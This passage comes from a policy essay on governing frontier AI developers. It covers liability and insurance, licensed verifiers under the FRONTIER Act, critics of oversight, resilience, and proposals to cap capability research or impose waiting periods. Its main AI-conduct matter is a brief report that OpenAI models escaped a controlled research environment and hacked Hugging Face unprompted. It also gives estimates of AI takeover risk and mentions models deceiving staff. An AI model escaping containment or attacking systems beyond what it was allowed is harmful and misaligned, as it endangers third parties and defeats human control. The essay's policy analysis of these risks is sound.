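| Strict liability and insurance, premium follows safety | 2.30 | 0.10% | 5.0 |
| Shared liability among five companies, perfect bargaining | 3.00 | 0.05% | 2.5 |
| Strict liability and damages of 4.6 for each of 1,000 near misses per disaster | 3.91 | 0.02% | 1.0 |

The arrangements near the bottom of the table also depend on the strongest assumptions. For example, insurers may be unwilling to sell a $600 billion policy. Anthropic has warned its investors that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. If no insurer sold such a policy, a law requiring developers to have one would amount to a ban on frontier AI. Requiring less cover would still help with smaller harms.

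Compulsory insurance also requires a regulator, because someone has to decide how much cover a developer needs. Weil expects regulators to do this by estimating the most harm that a particular system is likely to cause. They would have to judge how dangerous the system is, but not which safeguards it needs.

### Licensed private inspectors

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on underinvestment, developed a different proposal with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In what they call regulatory markets, the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for customers and answer to the government for the results.

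Current bills call such a body an independent verification organisation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, summarises the case for these organisations. Supporters argue that rules fixed in advance go out of date, that private verifiers are closer to the technology than any agency, and that competition should push verifiers to keep their methods current. Dean Ball has argued for a version of this approach, which the nonprofit Fathom turned into model legislation.

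The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. The House of Representatives text applies this requirement to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Congress would set the goal that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, and each prospective verifier would propose its own tests and methods. The Commerce Department would license verifiers that had adequate methods and were independent of the AI industry.

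The developer would then hire a licensed verifier and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. Its assessments would include models the developer uses only internally. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate.

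The bill's enforcement is weaker. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or not responding to its report, but the same part of the bill sets no fine for getting a bad report. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. For less urgent failings, the main pressure on the developer would be having to publish a redacted copy of each report.

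CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the company's support for the bill in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July. According to Mark's *No AI regulation until next year* (2026), the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not happen until next year. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, someone will have to introduce it again.

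California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have given developers a shield against lawsuits if they volunteered for verification and met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed this session, but LawAI expects similar bills to follow.

In the opening example, such a shield would work like the negligence rule, with the private organisation taking the court's place. The company would spend up to $2.39 billion to get the shield. If the standard cost $2.3 billion to meet, the shield would make people safer than strict liability alone. If it cost less than $1.39 billion, people would be worse off than with no shield. So whether a law like SB 813 helps or harms depends almost entirely on how demanding the private organisation is.

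Connecticut has gone further than any other state. Its AI law, which the law firm Hunton lists as enacted in May 2026, includes a pilot programme for verification. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). Fathom says companies would volunteer, and those that passed would get a seal of approval and some help if they were sued. LawAI describes that help as support in court but not complete protection.

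The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, so it has produced no results. Even good results would be weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because checking compliance with privacy and consumer laws is a much more familiar job than judging whether a frontier model might help someone build a biological weapon. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

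### Who chooses and pays the inspector

LawAI's main objection to these schemes is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Strict verifiers might then lose customers to lenient ones, pushing standards down towards the lowest level that the licensing agency will accept. Under a law like SB 813, verifiers would compete to offer the cheapest protection from lawsuits.

AI evaluators are already exposed to this pressure. Many are small organisations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies whose products they assess, according to Tech Policy Press. AVERI, a new auditing institute, is trying to avoid this by relying on donations. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed for 14 staff and two years of work. That could pay for research into how to audit well, but hardly for continuous inspection of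 every frontier developer.

Supporters of verification accept part of the criticism. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest of three because developers would simply hire an outside auditor. Fathom prefers government-licensed evaluators bound by rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. The FRONTIER Act would require such rules, though it leaves the Commerce Department to write most of them. The department could order a second assessment to check a verifier's findings. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

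How well the threat of losing a licence deters leniency depends on how often the government checks verifiers' work. Suppose a verifier earns $100 million a year from a developer and its licence is worth $1 billion. If it approves a model with a 0.25 per cent annual chance of disaster, and only a disaster would expose its leniency, its expected loss is $2.5 million a year, far less than it earns from the developer. To make leniency unprofitable, the government would have to catch it at least 10 per cent of the time, before a disaster happened. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes verifiers immune from suits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

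LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that is lenient with a dangerous developer risks its own money. In the example, an insurer that priced its $600 billion policy for a 0.02 per cent chance of disaster when the real chance was 0.25 per cent would lose about $1.4 billion a year on average. The prospect of that loss is a much better reason to inspect carefully than the possible loss of a licence.

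But insurers have limited money too. If this one had only $50 billion, its average loss from the same mistake would be $115 million a year, and it might collect premiums for decades before the disaster came. The developer could also look for the insurer least worried about the risk. Compulsory insurance therefore needs a regulator to make sure insurers can pay, or the judgment-proof problem moves from the developer to its insurer.

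A simpler remedy would keep the verifiers but have the government assign them to developers and pay them from a common levy. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a similar arrangement. This remedy would give up the competition for customers that Hadfield and Clark wanted, but verifiers could still compete for assignments by showing that they find more problems.

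### When nobody can sue

Liability deters a company only if victims can prove their case, which will often be difficult in AI. An attacker might use several companies' models along with ordinary software, and the best evidence of what each model contributed might be on the developers' own servers. In the example, if victims of a disaster had only a one-in-four chance of winning, the company's expected loss would be the same as if it could lose only $100 billion. It would then spend nothing on safety, but with the $600 billion policy added, it would spend $0.92 billion.

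Some harms would never reach a court. Weil doubts that anyone could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation. He also describes a company that publishes details of its technology, which helps competitors catch up and pushes the leading companies to release products carelessly. If one of those products caused a disaster, the victims could not plausibly sue the company that published the details. Foreign developers with few assets in the victims' country would also be hard to hold liable, and governments that build AI systems are often immune from lawsuits.

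Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from, and they would learn very little from years without one. A company with a 0.25 per cent annual chance of causing a disaster has about a 95 per cent chance of going 20 years without one. For a company with a 0.02 per cent annual chance, the figure is 99.6 per cent. An insurer that watched both companies for two decades would probably be unable to tell which was more than ten times as dangerous.

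Insurers would therefore have to rely on tests of the models and inspections of the companies, and Weil says the science behind both needs to improve. According to an August commentary in Fortune (2026), there is currently no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from one with mediocre ones. Licensed verifiers could provide that information, so insurance and verification may work better together than either would alone. But both would depend on the same measurements a government inspector would need. Courts have one advantage because they can examine what went wrong, but they lose much of it in Weil's near-miss cases, where they would have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

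If a catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, there would be no trial and no payout. The company could be deterred only by what it had to pay beforehand, in premiums or in damages for near misses. Insurers can't charge for a loss they will never have to pay, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from near-miss damages. Weil recognises that this might fail, and writes that governments may need to consider an approval system like the one for new drugs if there are strong reasons to think such warnings will be rare.

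## The case against relying on outside oversight

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks AI companies don't need new laws to make them careful. In September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development, he argued that people won't use AI agents "that don't do what they ask". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. Zuckerberg (2026) predicted that any lab neglecting alignment, the work of making such systems pursue the goals people intend, "will fall behind".

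If he is right, oversight mostly adds cost to work that companies would do anyway. Other critics trust the companies less than he does but trust governments even less, and some would rather prepare society to withstand harm from AI. Evidence against one of these arguments does not refute the others.

### Safety as a selling point

Zuckerberg's evidence is that Meta delayed Muse, its personal agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar view from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang said a company should pause when it notices that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

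Commercial pressure works well for harms to the buyer. If an agent deletes files, orders the wrong goods or leaks private messages, its user finds out and may switch to a competitor. Muse handles personal information, so Meta had a commercial reason to make it secure.

Buyers have much less reason to notice harm to strangers than harm to themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment during the company's own research, where customers' choices played no part, and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Some customers also want less safety. A fraudster wants an agent that does exactly what its user asks, so making agents obey their users protects the users better than it protects everyone else.

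OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks and adding controls, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Zuckerberg's supporters could fairly call this self-correction, but it came after the attack, and a company may not get the chance to correct itself after a much worse one.

In the opening example, the $400 billion company spends $1.39 billion on safety when left alone. If each dollar of safety spending brought in an extra 50 cents of profit from customers who value safety, the company would spend $2.08 billion, and the chance of disaster would halve. To reach society's best level of $3.91 billion, it would need to earn back 92 cents on every dollar. That return is plausible for work that makes a product more reliable, but hard to believe for work that stops a model from helping terrorists, which most customers notice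 only when the model refuses a harmless request.

Employees may care about dangers that customers never see. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. Resignations like his show that some staff feel strongly about these dangers, but leave the company with fewer people who do. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Coxon's warning built momentum for regulation, so part of its influence came from the prospect of outside rules.

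CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) notes that Zuckerberg also relies on liability. So does David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and now chair of the president's council of science advisers. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December. Courts are a form of external oversight, so both men accept more of it than their rhetoric suggests. Relying on liability also leaves the problem of companies that could never pay for a catastrophe.

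### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped to make competition favour safety, in what they called a "race to the top". They expected that a careful company at the frontier would attract good researchers and win influence, and that rivals would copy its practices.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's. Dubach (2026) warns in *Two Anthropics* that the resemblance does not prove the theory, because all three companies faced similar regulatory pressure. If that pressure explains the resemblance, the frameworks are evidence in favor of oversight.

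The race can also lower safety standards. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, thinks Meta can now pull careful companies into such a race because its Muse Wonder model, released in October, ranks among the most capable. Amodei also doesn't treat the race as a substitute for law. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reports that he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with AI companies governing themselves.

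Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread between companies. Based on evidence up to May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster. This comparison overweights cheap practices, since any company can publish a framework. It would be stronger evidence if rivals copied an expensive practice that protects people other than their customers, where no law requires it.

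Embedded evaluators would be a good test of whether oversight needs to be compulsory. Anthropic committed in September to admitting them regardless of what its rivals did, and Zuckerberg says Meta already uses independent evaluators in several areas. If most frontier developers admitted evaluators voluntarily and kept them after an embarrassing report, the case for compulsory oversight would be considerably weaker. It would be stronger if companies sent the evaluators away when a competitor pulled ahead.

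### Governments have bad incentives too

Even if companies spend too little on safety, a government might not improve matters. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI developers impose large costs on others and may be moving too fast. He argues that supporters of regulation also need a reason to expect governments to do better.

Tabarrok doubts that governments will make AI developers invest enough in safety. Politicians answer to voters in one country until the next election, while most of the cost of a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations. He thinks this is why governments run up debts and subsidise fossil fuels. Governments also want AI for their armies and police, so he expects them to restrict civilian uses while pursuing the most dangerous ones. He sees a precedent in nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power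 and built enormous arsenals.

Tabarrok argues that good intentions may not help, because organised interests can redirect a law after it passes. Environmental campaigners in the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. He writes that oil and gas projects now have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so the law slows the move away from fossil fuels. He expects a permit system for AI models to go wrong in similar ways.

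Some later events support him. Dubach describes how the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to relax its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, punishing a developer for keeping its safety limits. In March 2026, however, a federal judge called the punishment illegal retaliation and granted a preliminary injunction.

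The administration has also kept its rules for new models secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are responding to danger or to politics. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a framework, reportedly finalised in early August, that is voluntary only in name. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw models in June.

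One reader replied to Tabarrok that companies are no better, since they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that owners do look ahead, because the price of an asset reflects its future income. A farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil, for example, because that would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer bears that loss because he owns the soil, whereas a company's share price reflects only the harm its owners expect to pay for.

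The opening example can be used to compare a short-sighted government with a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose officials choose the level of safety spending that minimises its cost plus the harm they count. They will want more safety spending than the $400 billion company does if they count at least 8 per cent of the $5 trillion loss. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the losses were spread in proportion to output, American officials could ignore all the harm abroad and two-thirds of the harm at home, and still want more safety spending than the company.

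The result depends on the size of the company. If it had $2 trillion to lose, officials would have to count at least 40 per cent of the harm to want as much safety as the company does, so a government that ignored harm to foreigners would want less. The calculation also assumes that officials know which safety work is useful.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that regulation often misfires but that unregulated development looks even more dangerous. He compared regulation to operating on a patient who would probably die otherwise. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought the operation might kill the patient. He worried that strong regulation could lead to totalitarian control, or put AI in the hands of governments that were worse at alignment than companies.

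The minimum regulation Kokotajlo proposed would make companies disclose what their internal systems can do and justify their claims about how those systems will behave. That would give officials little power to abuse. Ngo's worry applies much more to a government that can take over development or decide who may continue.

Published test results and decisions would help settle the argument. Tabarrok's case would be weaker if government testers regularly found dangers that companies had missed and applied the same standard to the administration's friends and critics. It would be stronger if officials were lenient with military suppliers or blocked models for reasons unrelated to the tests.

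### The "DMV for AI"

Sacks makes the more practical complaint that oversight would cause delays. In August 2026, he said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. Kahn reports that Sacks predicted models would wait in line for approval while China adopted no such constraints. In June, Sacks had warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

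On those figures, the 45-day notice period in ARI's blueprint would use up between a sixth and a quarter of the American lead if it delayed a developer by its full length. If it delayed every generation of models that long and Chinese developers faced no such delay, the lead would disappear after four to six generations. The loss would be smaller if companies could do other useful work during the notice period, or if Chinese developers depended on copying American models.

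In a July post, Sacks cited Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, as evidence against AI regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reads the post as an answer to Anthropic's proposal for a power to block models. But that proposal was only five weeks old and was not law, so it can't have helped China catch up. Marcus likewise argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap for reasons other than excessive American regulation. Kahn adds that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI content.

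If the United States introduced mandatory reviews, the number of days each developer lost would be easy to measure. Sacks would have a good case if reviews regularly overran and American developers lost ground to foreign competitors faster than before. It would be harder to show that the reviews caused the lost ground, because many other things affect the gap.

### Whose rules would they be?

Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its regulator to its own advantage. Eric Miller details the charge in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that a rich company can afford independent tests and complicated compliance work, while a start-up with ten employees can't. He adds that strict rules would hold back open models, which anyone can download and run, and push their users to pay companies like Anthropic instead.

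Amodei replied that he tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Anthropic's June framework exempts Miller's start-up, but not a company just above the framework's $500 million revenue threshold. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that company would spend almost 10 per cent of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its annualised August revenue of $65 billion.

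Kahn concedes that large firms usually find it easier to comply with rules, but he thinks competition can survive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety laws. But opening a restaurant is much cheaper than training a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

Many critics go further and say that Amodei exaggerates the danger to get the rules he wants. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology, and that many experts with no stake in these companies share his concern. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is strong evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence about the rules, since a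 sincere executive can still prefer the ones that suit his company.

David Karpf, who also thinks Amodei is sincere, has the opposite worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he argues that the industry will write rules that are too weak. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that an embedded evaluator who earns a fifth as much and sits beside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Karpf wants stronger government enforcement, whereas Sacks wants less regulation.

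Karpf's fear has already come true in one case. According to Yank-Jacobs, Zuckerberg wrote the safety statement that AI executives signed at the White House in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Yank-Jacobs considers it toothless. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, agrees with Karpf that regulation is necessary and that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

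If Sacks's version of the capture charge is right, Anthropic will push for expensive requirements that its smaller rivals struggle to meet. Under Karpf's version, large developers will instead push to choose their own inspectors and limit the regulator's powers. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, with its self-certifying evaluators and reliance on the courts, fits Karpf's version better. Both could be right if Congress passed a law that required a lot of paperwork but had little enforcement.

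No company has got its way in Congress yet. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. If a law passes, the changes each company lobbied for will be better evidence of capture than anyone's motives. It would then be worth watching whether companies just above the threshold drop out.

### Preparing for harm instead

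Another objection is that even good oversight of a few developers will miss much of the danger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect very capable models to remain widely available. Besides aligning leading companies' models or trying to stop dangerous ones from spreading, society would then need resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. For example, a hospital with good backups can survive a cyberattack whichever model the attacker used.

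Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a "normal" technology, in a broad sense that includes electricity and the internet. In the new essay, the three researchers call AI transformative but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology improves, which would leave time to strengthen defences. They call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk and want it to become central.

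They don't oppose oversight of developers. They favour a broad set of defences that includes alignment, want early warning of AI systems that can automate AI research, and accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They criticise people who make slower progress the main defence, or who protect existing institutions from any change. Their essay therefore supports focusing a smaller share of the available effort on frontier developers.

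The opening example shows how the two approaches interact. Suppose better preparation halves the damage from a disaster, from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion. The table shows safety spending plus expected harm, in billions of dollars, excluding the cost of preparation.

| | Company left alone | Best safety spending for society |
|---|---|---|
| No extra resilience | 13.9 | 4.9 |
| Damage halved | 7.6 | 4.2 |

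Resilience is most valuable where oversight fails. It saves $6.25 billion if nobody oversees the company, but only $0.7 billion if the company already spends the right amount on safety. Perfect oversight becomes less valuable when society is well prepared, but it would still save $3.4 billion.

If a harm is small enough for the company to pay for all the damage, however, taxpayer-funded preparation that halves the damage also halves the company's liability. In this model, the company then cuts its safety spending until the expected harm is back where it started, and it keeps the savings.

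Resilience may also be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But the money still has to be turned into working defences, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

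Defenders also need to know what the latest models can do, and developers usually find out first. A power company, for example, can't prepare for a new kind of cyberattack unless someone tells it what those models are capable of. Compulsory testing and incident reports could supply that information. Some disasters would leave nobody to recover, so the only defence would be to prevent them at the source.

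How much weight to put on resilience therefore depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the first round, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the agents begin to succeed, institutions may have much less time to adapt than the researchers expect. The weight on resilience should also depend on how much damage people do with widely available models. If the damage stays low as those models become more capable, preparation is working. If it rises despite heavy spending on defence, more of the effort should go into controlling what developers build and release.

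## The case that rules must also limit the speed of development

A frontier developer can meet every safety duty described so far and still build stronger models as fast as it can. Some people in the industry think this speed is itself the problem. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI systems may soon take over AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

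The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison was reporting 1,324 signatures. According to an early count quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8 per cent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The signatories are therefore a small minority, though an unusually senior one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, but they gave up little by doing so because it called only for preparation. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted its own international agreement on AI, thought the statement understated the danger.

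Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study would greatly reduce the risk.

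### Work that money cannot hurry

Amodei's argument depends on safety research needing time as well as money. Suppose that in the opening example, a company can usefully spend only $1 billion a year on safety, because each experiment builds on the one before. A company two years away from a dangerous level of capability could usefully spend only $2 billion before reaching it, even if the law required $3.91 billion. The remaining chance of disaster would be 0.14 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. An extra year would cut it to 0.05 per cent.

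After paying for the extra work, society would be about $3.3 billion better off. People would probably lose far more than that by waiting a year for better models, so on these numbers slowing down would be a mistake.

The case for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, therefore depends on the danger being much greater than the 1 per cent in the example, or the loss being much greater than $5 trillion. Many supporters of pacing believe both are. The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published proposals for American rules in August. As an illustration, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suppose that AI development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that strong domestic rules could reduce this to around 40 per cent. Even if a takeover cost only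 $5 trillion, that reduction would be worth $1.75 trillion. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has much less reason to accept a speed limit, but may still want mandatory testing.

### Reserving computing power for safety

Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to run finished models for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Safety research would get five times as much computing power as Gan assumed for his hypothetical company, and capability research would get a tenth as much.

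A company would be tempted to label capability research as safety research, and inspectors would often struggle to tell the difference. The publication requirement is meant to remove this temptation, because a company that used its safety chips to find a better training method would fund the work alone and then have to give the method to its rivals.

Companies do too little safety research when anyone can use the results, and liability doesn't solve this problem. The rule would also help here by requiring every company to contribute, but it wouldn't require the work to be good. Publication would let outsiders see that a project was pointless, and some companies might care about the embarrassment, but the project would still count toward their quota.

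Openness also has a drawback, because a company that has to publish everything may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, making the results less relevant to its real models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, let companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval, and move towards 25 per cent once the arrangement was producing more safety progress than capability progress.

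### Capping capability research

In November, two members of the same group proposed limiting capability research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. A cap would limit the share of computing power that went to capability research, for example to 15 per cent. The broad definition of capability research covers experiments, training and data preparation, as well as the computing power spent on a customer's conversation if the company later trains a model on it.

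Their sample disclosure uses invented figures to show a company spending 64 per cent of its computing power on capability research and 4 per cent on other research, including safety. No frontier developer has published verified figures. Disclosure would therefore be useful even without a cap, because it would let a company that said it was slowing down prove it.

With a cap on the chips it can use to develop better models, a company would give up less by doing safety research. Without a cap, any chip used for safety could have been used for development instead. Once the company has reached the cap, it can't use more chips for development, so a safety experiment costs it only the money that a customer would have paid to use the chips. The company might still prefer that money, which is why the August proposal also included a minimum for safety.

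The cap would also have unwelcome effects. Companies would gain more from any discovery that got better results out of each chip, so they would look harder for one. The cap would also allow more capability research as a company's total computing power grew, because it is a fixed percentage of that total. If a company's computing power doubled every year, capability research cut from 64 to 15 per cent of the total would return to its old level in a little over two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability research steady.

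Limits on the speed of development look easier to enforce than most safety rules. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things outsiders can verify now or in the near future, partly because few companies have enough of it to matter. However, counting chips is easier than classifying what they do, and Larsen and Dean admit that they have no precise definition of capability research. Auditors would also need to know how many chips a company has, because it could hide some.

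### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei prefers a waiting period. Under his November proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. The company could sell the model in the meantime.

This would weaken a company's incentive to avoid a release test by keeping a powerful model in-house. The model would be of little use for research at first, so the company would have more reason to release it. The public would then see new capabilities before those capabilities sped up AI development, which Lifland and colleagues think would help society respond.

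A compulsory wait would also make careful testing cheaper. In the opening example, the company halves its safety spending from $1.39 billion to $0.69 billion when each dollar of safety work also loses it a dollar of business through delay. If the delay hurt only because rivals' research was moving ahead, tests finished during the wait would add no delay, and the company would go back to spending $1.39 billion. But tests that delayed a sale would be as expensive as before.

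People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose this rule than to oppose a cap on computing. A company loses little by going without its newest model for three months if models contribute little to AI research, but if they contribute a lot, the rule slows development when slowing it matters most. Auditors would need to see how staff used each model and decide what counted as AI research, and companies could exploit exceptions for safety work.

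### A ceiling on risk

Computing power and waiting times are only stand-ins for danger. Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate the danger itself. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over the coming month would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep the average below a limit.

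Lifland and colleagues give 1 per cent a month as an example of a limit on the risk of catastrophe. If three companies each ran that risk for a year and a half, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. They point out that US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They propose a much higher limit for AI because they doubt that the United States could get the risk much lower on its own while staying ahead of China.

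Under a ceiling, assessors would let a developer move faster in return for almost anything that made it safer, such as choosing a less efficient but safer design, paying for better monitoring, or withdrawing a model that had tried to deceive staff. A computing cap offers no such reward, since a company with excellent safeguards gets the same 15 per cent as a reckless one.

That uniformity also protects companies from unfair treatment. Under rules based on risk assessments, officials could punish a company they disliked by pressuring its assessors, and bias in the estimates would be hard to prove. Companies would pressure the assessors too. A ceiling on near-term risk might also do little to encourage research that takes several years to produce results. By November the group had decided that assessment-based rules were the wrong way to slow development for now. The dispute is mainly about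 how well outsiders can measure safety.

### A year, or many years

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time some of these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also assessed two steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. The company is trying out a 14-day waiting period, and it delayed a pretraining run (the long first stage of training a model) by six weeks.

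| Measure | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
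| 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year before the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself |

These projections are rough. The waiting-period figures are the middle of a wide range, and the estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements without waiting. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

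The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the individual numbers. A waiting period delays the use of each new model but lets the company do research with older ones, whereas a tight cap on computing power slows everything. A pretraining delay does very little if the researchers keep working in the meantime. If AI research depends less on computing power than the group assumed in its model, though, the cap would delay progress by less than a year.

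Larsen and Dean think that even a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, which is their main disagreement with Amodei. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland reads him as expecting domestic rules to achieve most of this reduction in risk. Amodei doesn't say so directly, and he also wants the United States to seek cooperation with China.

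Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks only an international agreement could provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate. If China refused any deal, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

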